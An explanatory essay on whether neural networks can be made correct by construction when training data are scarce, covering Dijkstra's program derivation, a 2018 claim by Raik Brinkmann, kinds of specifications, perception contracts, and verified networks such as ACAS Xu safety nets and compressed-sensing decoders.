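# Correct-by-construction machine learning and the problem of small data sets

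## The claim that small data rules out correct-by-construction neural networks

A program is correct by construction when the steps that build it guarantee that it meets its specification, so no separate proof is needed. A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Programmers have pursued the idea since the late 1960s, and chip designers use a version of it. In machine learning, an engineer instead collects examples of inputs with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose model, very often a neural network, until the model reproduces them. It is far from obvious that anyone can make such a learned component correct by construction, and a shortage of examples makes this harder.

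In the spring of 2018, Raik Brinkmann, who ran a firm selling proof tools to chip designers, said there would be no solution for neural networks with little data. New applications often start with little data. If he was right, developers of those applications have to choose between using a neural network and having a system that is correct by construction.

### Testing, proving and deriving

The simplest way to gain confidence in a program is to run it on some inputs and check the outputs. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) points out that such tests reach only a limited number of scenarios. A passed test covers only the case it tried, so a bug can remain in a scenario that nobody tested. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes a failed test as establishing that at least one case breaks the rule.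 Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, covers every run.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves the function correct. A function of two yes/no inputs has only four cases, which an engineer can check quickly. But a colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million colour values with 256 settings each, so the number of possible photographs has more than four million digits, which is far too many to test.

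Tests and proofs both need a specification, because without one nobody can tell a right output from a wrong one. The specification of a single function usually consists of a precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states how the output must relate to the inputs.

In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra reversed the usual order of writing a program and then proving it correct. He started from the specification and derived a program that meets it, reasoning that somebody usually has to construct the program anyway. He reported that he and his colleagues had built a whole multiprogramming system, which runs several processes at once, in this way. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he said that effective programmers "should not introduce the bugs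 to start with".

A small example from Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) shows the method at work. The task is to set a variable m to the larger of two fixed numbers x and y. The postcondition is:

(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y

Its first clause suggests trying the assignment m := x, which gives m the value of x. When would that achieve the whole postcondition? A rule of the calculus answers this mechanically: replace every m in the postcondition by x, and whatever remains must hold before the assignment runs. What remains is (x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y, and all of it is trivially true except x ≥ y. Dijkstra called such a condition the weakest precondition, the least one has to assume for the step to be sure of success. He put it in front of the assignment as a guard, so that m := x runs only if x ≥ y. That leaves the case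 x < y uncovered, and there the program would abort. The same calculation for m := y yields the guard y ≥ x. Together the guards cover every pair of numbers:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
 ▯ y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

The program is now finished, and so is its proof. (When x and y are equal either line may run, and both are right.)

Loops take more ingenuity. To find the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, Dijkstra copied them into x and y and chose a relation that every pass of the loop must preserve: x and y are both positive and have the same greatest common divisor as the original pair. Each pass subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which preserves the relation and lowers x + y, so the loop cannot run forever. It stops when x equals y, and x is then the answer. Dijkstra admitted that somebody has to invent the preserved relation, and he did not present his calculus as an algorithm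 for producing programs. A programmer who uses it may get stuck, but any program they complete with it is known to be correct.

*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier language models on writing programs together with proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step holds. A program succeeds if it terminates with an acceptable output on every input that satisfies the precondition, whereas ordinary code generation only has to pass a finite set of tests. The paper uses Dijkstra's approach of developing program and proof together, because the choice of program affects how hard the proof is. For example, a recursive program that finds the largest element of a list has a proof that mirrors the postcondition. A shorter program that sweeps through the list with a running maximum needs an extra lemma about arbitrary starting values, which the specification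 doesn't suggest. Models that planned program and proof jointly solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more of the tasks than the better of two simpler workflows. Lean's guarantee covers the program, however unreliable the model that wrote it, but doesn't help when the neural network itself is the product.

Chip design applies the principle to a chain of translations. Engineers describe a circuit at register-transfer level, specifying which registers hold which values and how the values move from one clock tick to the next. A synthesis tool turns this description into logic gates, and a place-and-route tool positions the gates and wires on the silicon. Each translation has to preserve what the previous stage fixed, and checks along the way confirm that it does. The guarantee covers only the translations, so a mistake in the first description carries through to the silicon.

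In all these cases, the question is whether a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. For Dijkstra's small program, S is the program, E allows any pair of numbers, and Φ is the postcondition. For a car with automatic emergency braking, S comprises the camera, the neural network that recognises objects, the brake controller and the vehicle; E is the road and everything moving on it; and Φ might be that the car keeps a safe distance from every object. Verification takes S, E and Φ as given and, if it terminates, either confirms that S satisfies Φ in E or produces a counterexample, a run on which Φ fails. Correct-by-construction design takes only E and Φ as given and produces an S that satisfies Φ in E.

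### What training does

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output feeds the next layer. Once the layout is fixed, the weights alone determine what the network computes.

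Training is the search for a useful setting of the weights. Take the spam detector that serves as the running example in Stanford's *ML Advice Lecture*. An engineer gathers n emails x₁ to xₙ, labels each as spam or not (y₁ to yₙ), and chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer f(x; w), computed with weights w, lies from the label. The training algorithm then lowers the average loss over the examples:

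L(w) = (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, shifts each weight slightly in the favourable direction, and repeats this many times.

A detector can have a low L and still fail on new emails. A program that memorised all n emails with their labels and answered "not spam" to everything else would make no errors on the training data but would miss all new spam. Engineers therefore keep some labelled emails out of training and measure the error rate on those to estimate generalisation, the performance on inputs that were not in the training data. This estimate is an average and holds only for emails from the same source. The Stanford lecturers suggest checking whether spam from Europe differs from spam from Africa, and they warn that spam changes because adversaries are behind it.

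So training is also a construction step, but of a different kind from Dijkstra's. Suppose someone trains a model to find the larger of two numbers and has three examples: (2, 5) gives 5, (1, 7) gives 7, and (3, 4) gives 4. A function that always returns the second number fits all three, so its loss is zero and the algorithm has nothing left to improve. In Dijkstra's calculus, the same candidate, m := y, comes with the condition y ≥ x, which shows that the case x > y still has to be handled. Training attaches no such condition, and zero loss shows only that the model fits each of the n examples, not that it is correct for all inputs. A derivation can also get stuck, whereas training always produces some network, right or wrong. In a round of industry forecasts for 2018 posted by his company, OneSpin, Brinkmann made the general point that machine learning is essentially a statistical method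 and very different from traditional engineering practice.

### Brinkmann's answer

OneSpin (2018) described itself in an April 2018 press release as a provider of formal verification for digital integrated circuits. Brinkmann thus came from an industry that routinely uses proof and has a commercial interest in selling it. Ed Sperling interviewed him for the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering in *Finding And Fixing ML's Flaws*, which appeared in late April or the first days of May 2018. OneSpin's list of press coverage places the interview slightly above an article announcing a workshop for the following week, on 26 April, and a reader linked to it among news items of 2 May in the comments under ePanorama's *3 AI misconceptions IT leaders must dispel* (2017).

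Brinkmann started from an objective much like Dijkstra's, "to not have a problem in the first place". He said the methods to achieve this in machine learning did not exist yet, and he wanted developers to start by examining where their data came from. Sperling then said that newer applications often lack much training data, and asked whether that makes correctness by construction harder. Brinkmann agreed, and added that "there won't be a solution if you stick with neural networks".

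His reason was that this kind of analysis is difficult with neural networks, which is weaker than his verdict because a difficult analysis may still be possible. Later in the same conversation, he mentioned interesting papers on verifying networks and said he expected them to lead to practical solutions, even if a complete mathematical proof might remain unattainable.

Asked for an alternative, he first named reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. It explores far more than a fixed data set contains, and he credited its practitioners with analysing whether their systems cope with unknown situations, but he conceded that no exploration can cover the whole space. This is an odd answer to Sperling's question, because reinforcement learning changes where the experience comes from, while the model that learns from it is often still a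 neural network. It also needs a simulator or a real environment to explore, so it helps with scarce data only where generating more is feasible.

His other candidate, probabilistic or Bayesian learning, fits the question better. The learner starts from explicit assumptions about which explanations are plausible and revises their probabilities as data come in. Brinkmann had in mind systems that learn concepts. Such a system would learn the digit 9 by constructing a short algorithm that can draw it in different ways, rather than by matching pixels against thousands of pictures. People could read and verify this algorithm, and it would need less computing power than a network. He agreed with Sperling's comparison to a two-year-old, who needs one or two cats, not 10,000 images, to learn what a cat is. He thought real applications were "maybe two or three years" away, which meant 2020 or 2021.

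### The argument in four premises

Brinkmann stated his conclusion in a few sentences, with very little argument. The following reconstruction goes well beyond what he wrote, and he might not have agreed with all of it.

1. Correctness needs a specification that covers every admissible input.
2. In machine learning, labelled examples stand in for that specification.
3. A few examples say little about the right output for other inputs.
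4. A neural network offers no other ground for trusting its behaviour on those inputs.

From these it follows that nobody can make a neural network correct by construction from a few examples.

The first premise is the standard of formal verification, which Li and colleagues apply to written programs. The second describes common practice, above all in perception, where nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Brinkmann's remarks elsewhere support the third and fourth. He said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Uses and limitations of AI in chip design* that training data must represent the scenarios one needs to worry about, and that covering all the relevant cases is difficult when there are many inputs. He told Sperling in *New Design Approaches At 7/5nm* that engineers can measure how a network behaves on the training set but have limited visibility into how it interpolates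 from it. In a panel discussion that Sperling reported in *Machine Learning's Limits*, he thought machine learning worked best where engineers control the space of use and a human can still tell reasonable behaviour from unreasonable.

Only the third premise concerns the amount of data, and it proves less about scarcity than it seems to. Labelled examples completely specify a task only when there is one for every possible input, as with the four cases of two yes/no inputs. No data set comes close to this for photographs. The number of possible photographs has four million digits, so a million labelled images cover hardly more of them than a hundred do. Taken strictly, the argument therefore counts against every neural network trained on photographs, however many there were. Scarcity matters only if "correct" means something weaker, such as a low error rate that holds with stated confidence,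 because a large sample can support such a claim when a small one cannot. Brinkmann moved between the two senses, and used the weaker one when he told Sperling that the big question for chips that run AI is whether the result "is accurate enough".

The other premises also have weak points. The first is stricter than some applications need. For the emergency brake, it would already be valuable to know that a speck of noise in the image cannot make the network miss a pedestrian. The second is false for tasks whose rule can be written down, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Data are not scarce for these tasks either, because the rule can label any number of examples. The third does not account for what an engineer may know about a task before seeing any examples. An engineer who has the example (2, 5) with the answer 5, and knows that the order of the numbers is irrelevant, can add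 (5, 2) with the same answer. This rules out the function that always returns the second number. The fourth is a claim that something does not exist, so a single method that proves a useful property of a trained network over a whole range of inputs would refute it.

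## What a learned component can be correct about

Premise 1 requires a specification that covers every admissible input, and premise 2 replaces that specification with labelled examples. Whether the premises hold depends on how much of a task engineers can write down, which varies widely between tasks.

### Three kinds of specification

Engineers can fully specify the task of aircraft collision avoidance. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a controller called ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark for tools that verify neural networks. The controller receives five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and returns one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or clear of conflict. If engineers have a table with the right advisory for every combination of measurements,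 and a rule for rounding values that fall between entries, they have a complete specification, because the table and the rule determine whether an output is right for any admissible input.

Dijkstra's postcondition for the larger of two numbers is also complete, and it applies to a network as well as a program. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents two small networks with the same layout and different weights. One computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which equals the larger number for every pair. The other returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). Those answers are close, but neither equals a number in its pair, so that network is wrong.

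A partial specification rules out some outputs but does not determine which of the remaining ones is right. For example, the rule that a controller must never turn the steering wheel beyond a fixed limit leaves open which of the permitted angles keeps the car on the road, and a controller that never steers satisfies it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) addresses this problem in a cruise controller. A car that always brakes to a stop is safe, so the paper adds a softer requirement that the safety mechanism should interfere as little as possible. A component can have both kinds of specification. ACAS Xu's engineers also wrote nine separate properties for the network, one of which forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but permits any of the four turns.

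Engineers building a pedestrian detector usually have only images in which somebody has marked the pedestrians. Researchers call this "data as specification", meaning that the labelled examples are the only statement of correct behaviour. These examples define the right output only for the images they contain. A pixel-level definition that covers every image may be impossible to write, because it would have to distinguish people from statues and posters in any weather and from any angle. This difficulty comes from the task, so it would equally affect a hand-written detector or the concept-learning systems that Brinkmann preferred.

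Requirements in ordinary language help only partly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) requires correct detection of each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and positional accuracy high enough to avoid collisions. Engineers can work out suitable numbers, but the people who labelled the images still determine what counts as a pedestrian.

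The gap between a data set and a formal specification matters most when the data set is small or biased, or when non-experts labelled it. *Machine learning with requirements* describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers trying to detect the disease in chest scans used children's scans as the control group. Their models distinguished adults from children instead. The models were correct according to the labels, and only someone who knew what the labels were for could see that they were useless.

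### Deriving a requirement from the whole system

An engineer can define a collision without being able to define a pedestrian. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses this to find out what an automatic emergency brake needs from its camera. The requirement applies to the whole car, whose distance to the obstacle must always stay above zero. In the simulation, radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the brake controller relies on a neural network that classifies camera images. The simulated car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle.

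Dreossi and colleagues ran the simulation with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. U⁺ is the set of starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision when it uses the perfect classifier, and U⁻ is the same set for the always-wrong one. Outside U⁺, the car crashes however accurate the network is, so the network's errors are not the cause. Inside U⁻, those errors do no harm. The researchers call the part of U⁺ outside U⁻ the region of uncertainty. Safety depends on the network only in this region, so the system requirement constrains the network only there.

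They looked for errors in this region by generating pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying its position across the road, its distance and the brightness. Because they had put the car in every picture, they knew the right label without having to define a car. AlexNet, an established image classifier, missed some cars in the middle of the road. Such an error led to a collision when the braking car started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, but at the same speed from 45 metres it still stopped in time. Another network missed a car less than five metres away, which made no difference because the brake does not use the camera at that range.

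The method also works for networks trained on little data. In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network on about 800 simulated road images to recognise cows, and it classified 95% of 200 further images correctly. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the strength of red in the image, and found a cluster of images that the network misclassified. Most of these errors made the simulated car hit the cow. But the search covers only scenes that the image generator can draw, and finding no failures would not prove that there are none.

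A stricter version of the idea is the perception contract, which Miao and colleagues use. For every true state x of the car, the contract M(x) lists the estimates that the perception network may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the car stays within a set of safe states.
- Conformance: in every safe state and every environment under consideration, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).

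Suppose a controller keeps a car in its lane as long as the estimate of the car's offset from the centre is wrong by at most 0.3 metres. If the true offset is d, M(x) is the interval from d − 0.3 to d + 0.3. The contract does not involve pixels, and engineers can prove it correct from the car's mechanics and the controller's code. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) simplifies the task the same way by treating the network's output as the true value plus an error, so a safety proof needs only a bound on the error.

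Conformance is harder, because it concerns what the network does with real images. Earlier work on lane keeping proved correctness by program analysis but could check conformance only against recorded data. Miao and colleagues used data to estimate which true states could have produced each network output, and made the controller act on the riskiest of them. This prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had been unsafe. They attribute the other 12 to contracts that did not fully conform. A shortage of data therefore weakens the conformance step, even though the requirement was not derived from data.

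Deriving a component's requirement from its neighbours' contracts is still worthwhile. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) compares two requirements for selecting among 288 candidate designs for a governor, one component of a larger autonomous system. The first described only the mission and assumed ideal neighbouring components. It admitted 120 designs, 96 of which were unsafe when the neighbours performed only as well as their contracts required. The second was derived from those contracts and admitted only safe designs, though it admitted none once perception became too slow.

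### Which inputs should count

A specification for a camera network should cover the images that the camera will produce. It need not cover random noise, because no particular answer to noise is right. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will actually encounter the data manifold, and point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. The network must give every input in the region the same label as the example at its centre, a property known as local robustness. For an example x with label y, this means:

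for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, the network assigns y to x′

The number ε sets the size of the region. For example, a simplified emergency brake might have two inputs, speed from 0 to 40 miles per hour and distance from 0 to 60 metres. If both inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each region extends 2 miles per hour and 3 metres either way from its example. That is a rectangle of 4 by 6 in a space of 40 by 60, or 1% of the total. Ten examples cover at most 10% of the space, and less if their regions overlap, so the specification requires nothing in at least 90% of it.

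Larger regions would cover more, but they soon include inputs for which the label is wrong. With ε at 0.15, each region covers 9% of the space and ten could cover up to 90%. But the label "brake" from an example at 25 miles per hour and 30 metres would then also apply at 19 miles per hour and 39 metres, where braking may be unnecessary.

For images, the coverage is almost zero. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a region with ε at 0.05 takes up at most 0.1⁷⁸⁴ of the input space. Almost all of that space is noise, so it is fairer to count only real images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) did this and found no test images in the regions around the training images. Even the two most similar images of the same digit differ by clearly more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the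 2021 competition for network verifiers. With ε raised to 0.2, the region around an image of the digit 1 contained inputs that the network misclassified. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the failure has little to do with a shortage of data.

### Mining a specification from data

In specification mining, an algorithm infers a specification from data or other observations. Geng and colleagues mined specifications from the activations of units in a network trained to recognize digits. A unit is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, they recorded which units were active in at least 99% of the training images and which were inactive in at least 99%. These units and their states form the digit's activation pattern. They then used a verifier, which is a program that either proves a property for all inputs in a region or finds an input that violates it.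 The verifier proved that the network classifies every input with the pattern for 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 (84%) had the pattern.

This is far better than zero, but the proof establishes only that the network will classify such an input as a 1. Checking whether the input really is a 1 requires labels. No test image of another digit had the pattern, which is encouraging, but eight had a looser pattern made up of the units that behaved the same way in all training images of a 1.

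With only ten images of a 1, a unit would enter the pattern if it happened to be in the same state for all ten. A unit that is active for 90% of all genuine 1s has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of being active in all ten randomly chosen images, whereas with thousands of images it would almost certainly miss the 99% threshold. If it enters the pattern, it excludes a tenth of all genuine 1s, and a network has hundreds of units that could enter by accident. Any proof about the resulting pattern would still be valid, but it would probably apply to few new images.

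When there are few examples, too many candidate rules also fit them. From the three earlier examples of finding the larger of two numbers, a mining algorithm could infer both a real requirement, that the answer is never smaller than either input, and a coincidence, that the answer always equals the second input. Both rules fit all three examples, and only someone who knows the task can tell which one is required. When data are scarce, mining is therefore most useful for producing candidates for an expert to review.

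Specifications can sometimes come from a better source than data. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) mines specifications for networks in computer systems from reference algorithms, which are existing programs that do the same job. Engineers can run such a program on as many inputs as they like and check the mined rules against their own knowledge. This requires a reasonable existing program for the task, which new perception applications rarely have.

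### Requirements that come before the data

Bollig objects to complete specifications because writing down exactly when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Geng and colleagues agree that specifying such a task on the input space is no easier than programming it. The objection is convincing for perception but weaker for collision avoidance, where a network can still be useful as a compact replacement for a large table. It also does not apply to partial specifications. Bollig lists properties that people can formalise without defining a dog, such as robustness to small changes in the image. Premise 1 therefore holds only for full correctness.

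*Machine learning with requirements* goes further and argues that developers often know such requirements before they collect any data. One of its examples is a set of road videos with 41 possible labels and 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and it cannot move. Six leading video networks, trained in the ordinary way, broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose. The two traffic-light rules are only partial requirements, since a detector that reports every red light as green breaks neither, but enforcing them would prevent a car from having to act on a light labelled both red and green.

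The other case is the risk of developing diabetes. A patient's ten-year risk cannot be lower than their five-year risk, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Researchers trained separate models for each period from one to ten years on records from UK Biobank, a study with about 500,000 participants. The neural networks broke the rule at least once for more than 99% of patients, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, did so for around 20%. So even with a large data set, the networks did not learn a rule that anyone could have stated in advance. Here premise 2 describes a habit of developers, because nothing about the task forces them to rely on examples alone.

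The proposed remedy is to write the requirements first and use them at every later stage. Annotators see only the combinations of labels that the requirements permit, which prevents some mistakes. Developers can build some kinds of requirements into the network so that its outputs always satisfy them. They can also train on unlabelled examples by penalising any output that violates a requirement, which reduces the need for the labels that a new application lacks. The proposal includes the caveat that nobody knows all the requirements at the start and that some will change or conflict.

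*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests turning partial knowledge of what counts as a pedestrian into additional data, so that even a pedestrian detector can benefit from a partial specification. If a condition is sufficient for being a pedestrian, developers can generate positive examples that meet it. If a condition is necessary, they can generate negative examples that violate it. Because a pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, they can add snow to an existing image and keep its label. The paper also proposes a two-stage detector, in which an ordinary program classifies every input that the partial specification can decide and passes the rest to the network.

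Making a network meet a known requirement can raise or lower its accuracy. In *SMILE*, Francobaldi (2026) expects requirements to help when they agree with the data, especially if the data are scarce or noisy. One example is the requirement that a machine's condition can only get worse, used when predicting how long the machine will last. But if past hiring decisions reflect prejudice against women or minorities, a network that meets a fairness requirement will reproduce them less accurately. The lower score does not make it a worse network, because the labels record the behaviour that the requirement forbids.

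## Networks proved correct against a complete specification

The complete specification for collision avoidance is a table of the right advisories. For the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, engineers modelled how encounters between two aircraft may develop and scored every possible advisory in every situation. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight management computer has about an eighth of that. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table using much less memory. But a network sometimes gives a different advisory from the table, and a wrong turn can cause a collision.

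### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove these disagreements by construction. They work mainly at the German Aerospace Center, and they built their system for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. For the horizontal version, the steps are:

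1. Fix a grid of situations. With 32 distances to the intruder, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, there are 53,792 combinations. There is one such grid for each of 40 combinations of time to closest approach and previous advisory, so the total is about 2.15 million grid points.
2. Train a small network for each of the 40 grids on all of its points. No data are held out, because the network will never receive any other input. Memorising, which ruined the spam detector, is exactly what is wanted here.
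3. Run the networks on every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
4. Store every point where the network is wrong, together with the right advisory, in a small lookup table.
5. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest grid point and consult the lookup table first. If the point isn't there, use the network's answer.

The proof is that at every grid point, either the network matched the original table in step 3, or step 4 stored the correct advisory in the lookup table. This holds no matter how inaccurate the network is, since more mistakes only make the lookup table larger.

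| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network alone is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current avionics hardware, and each produces an advisory in under a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, when one per second is enough. Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB table. This comparison favors the networks, because the table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory. A plain list of the right advisories for the simplified grids, at one byte per grid point, would take only about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks with their lookup tables. The vertical system is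 larger than its list mainly because each stored mistake takes about 280 bytes. The researchers estimate that a denser format would shrink that system to about 20 MiB. The experiment establishes that the method gives correct answers, but it is weak evidence that the network saves memory.

The full operational system would be a better test of that. At a similar grid spacing, it has about 1.2 billion states in each horizontal grid and 130 million in each vertical one. Checking them all looks feasible. At the speed measured for the small horizontal system, 1.2 billion states would take about seven hours, though a larger network would be slower. The number of mistakes a network would make on a much richer table is harder to predict, and Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

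### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. The horizontal grid's bearings are nine degrees apart. It has entries at 48,000 and 56,000 feet but none in between, so an intruder at 51,000 feet gets the advisory for 48,000. The original system instead interpolates between the scores of neighbouring entries and may choose a different advisory, and the guarantee doesn't cover this difference.

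An earlier version from 2021, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, certified continuous regions. It divided the space of measurements into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was one the table gives at some corner. If the proof failed, the box went into the lookup table. This method covers the states between grid points, but it accepts any of the corners' advisories when they disagree.

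The stronger guarantee took more computation. With both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, there were 304,000 boxes to check. A fast, approximate verifier took about 15 minutes, and exact verifiers then took two days or more on the boxes it had left undecided. Letting the two speeds vary would have multiplied the number of boxes by 121.

Both versions prove that the network agrees with the table, but not that it avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, in which a network issues an advisory every second and the aircraft responds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Working backwards from collisions, they usually needed no more than a minute of computing to find an encounter that started at a safe distance and ended in a near miss. In one,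 the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back towards that path. Random testing would rarely reveal such cases. For encounters with a closing altitude gap, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near misses.

Bak and Tran did prove a version with rounded inputs safe for a range of speeds. They analysed the networks but not the table, so their work doesn't establish which was at fault. If the networks were, storing their mistakes would have prevented these encounters, but if the table was, a system that reproduces it perfectly would make the same turns.

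### Recovering a signal from too few measurements

A grid works when there are only a few inputs. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) proved networks correct over a continuous range of inputs, with no rounding. They describe these as the first that an automated verifier has proved to solve a precise computational task completely.

The task is to reconstruct a list of numbers from fewer measurements than there are numbers. Suppose the list has 50 entries, exactly five of which are non-zero, and each of those five lies between a known minimum and 1. A device returns 30 measurements, each a known weighted sum of the entries. Thirty equations can't normally determine 50 unknowns, but once someone knows which five entries are non-zero, ordinary algebra gives their values. The network therefore only has to find the five positions. From the measurements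 it calculates a score zᵢ for each entry xᵢ, and the specification is:

for every permitted list x and every position i: zᵢ > 0 if xᵢ ≠ 0, and zᵢ < 0 if xᵢ = 0

This specification is complete because it determines the right sign of every score. It also lets a computer generate labelled training data by inventing a list, multiplying it by the known weights to get the measurements, and using the original list as the label. At each training step, Bunel and colleagues generated two lists. One was random, with every non-zero entry at its minimum or maximum, since such lists tend to be the hardest. The other came from a search for lists on which the current network does badly. They trained on whichever list gave the larger loss, and added a penalty that made the network easier to verify.

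Training did not prove the network correct, so a verifier then checked each position. It calculated a lower bound on the score of an entry that should be non-zero, covering a whole set of lists at once. If the bound was above zero, the network was right on the entire set. If not, the verifier split the set by the position of the next non-zero entry and tried again on each part. It also ran the network on sample lists to look for counterexamples. For entries that should be zero, it used an upper bound in the same way. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five positions out of 50, and each allows infinitely many lists, but one calculation can often verify many of these choices at once.

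The verifier completed the proof for every network, with lists of up to 50 entries, and took from seconds to hours. In one setting with 30 entries and 15 measurements, the researchers also found a list that basis pursuit, a standard method for this task, reconstructs incorrectly. The network provably reconstructs that list correctly, but it has the advantage of using the known minimum size of the non-zero entries, which basis pursuit doesn't use.

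Such a network is not, strictly speaking, correct by construction, because the guarantee comes from a separate proof after training. But a developer who releases only networks that pass the proof has a procedure that yields either a correct network or nothing, much like a derivation that can get stuck. The developer has to repeat the procedure whenever the measuring device changes, whereas a classical algorithm carries over to the new device.

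Later work on a related task gives weaker evidence of correctness. *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing* (2025) trains a network to identify a few positive items from the results of pooled tests, even when some results are wrong. The paper measures how the network's outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and finds that the network has recovered which items went into which pool. This is good evidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem, but it doesn't prove that the network is correct for every input.

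### Writing the weights without training

Someone who knows the rule can also choose the weights directly. Bollig presents an example, a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. In *Designing Neural Networks Using Logical Specs* (2020), Singh, Vasic and Khurshid automated this without training data for specifications written in Alloy, a language for stating logical properties of relations.

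One of their examples is a network that decides whether a relation between two elements is a function, meaning that each element points to exactly one element. There are four yes/no inputs: a and b record where the first element points, and c and d where the second one does. The specification becomes "exactly one of a and b, and exactly one of c and d". Every unit in the network outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Three units are enough for "exactly one of a and b":

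- h₁ is 1 if a + b − 1 > 0, which happens when both are true.
- h₂ is 1 if −a − b + 1 > 0, which happens when neither is true.
- The output is 1 if −h₁ − h₂ + 1 > 0, which happens when h₁ and h₂ are both 0.

Three more units do the same for c and d, and a final unit combines the two results p and q by testing whether p + q − 1 > 0. The network's structure follows the formula, so each part has an obvious meaning.

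A solver proposed weights for these building blocks, choosing each from −1, 0 and 1. A verifier then looked for an input on which the block and the specification disagreed. If it found one, the solver's next proposal had to match the specification on that input. This resembles training on examples, except that every new example is one the current candidate gets wrong, and the process stops only when no such input exists.

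Singh and colleagues built networks for 17 properties of relations and two properties of linked lists. For relations among ten elements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and they used a solver to confirm that the networks match the specifications on all of them. They cite an earlier study in which ordinary trained models learned such properties well according to test data but did much worse over the whole input space. The method covers only yes/no classification of inputs made up of yes/no values, up to a fixed size.

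*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a procedure that turns essentially any circuit into a neural network by replacing each gate with a small network that does the same calculation. On a digital computer, the network reproduces the circuit exactly, even when numbers overflow, and its size grows with that of the circuit. So when somebody can write the algorithm down, there is rarely any doubt that a correct network exists. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) describes Cajal, a language in which a programmer specifies part of a network's algorithm and can leave the rest to training. The paper notes that no theory yet defines what it would mean for such a compiler to be correct. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights from a specification, and the resulting network itself needs certifying.

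### Correct code for a wrong network

"Correct by construction" can also refer to the software that runs a network. In *Correct by Construction Machine Learning*, Šinkarovs wrote an image-processing network in Agda, a programming language that, like Lean, checks proofs. The type of each array includes its dimensions, so a program that combines arrays of incompatible sizes or reads past the end of one won't compile. Agda also guarantees that the optimisation steps don't change the calculated values. The generated code runs about as fast as code from the standard tools.

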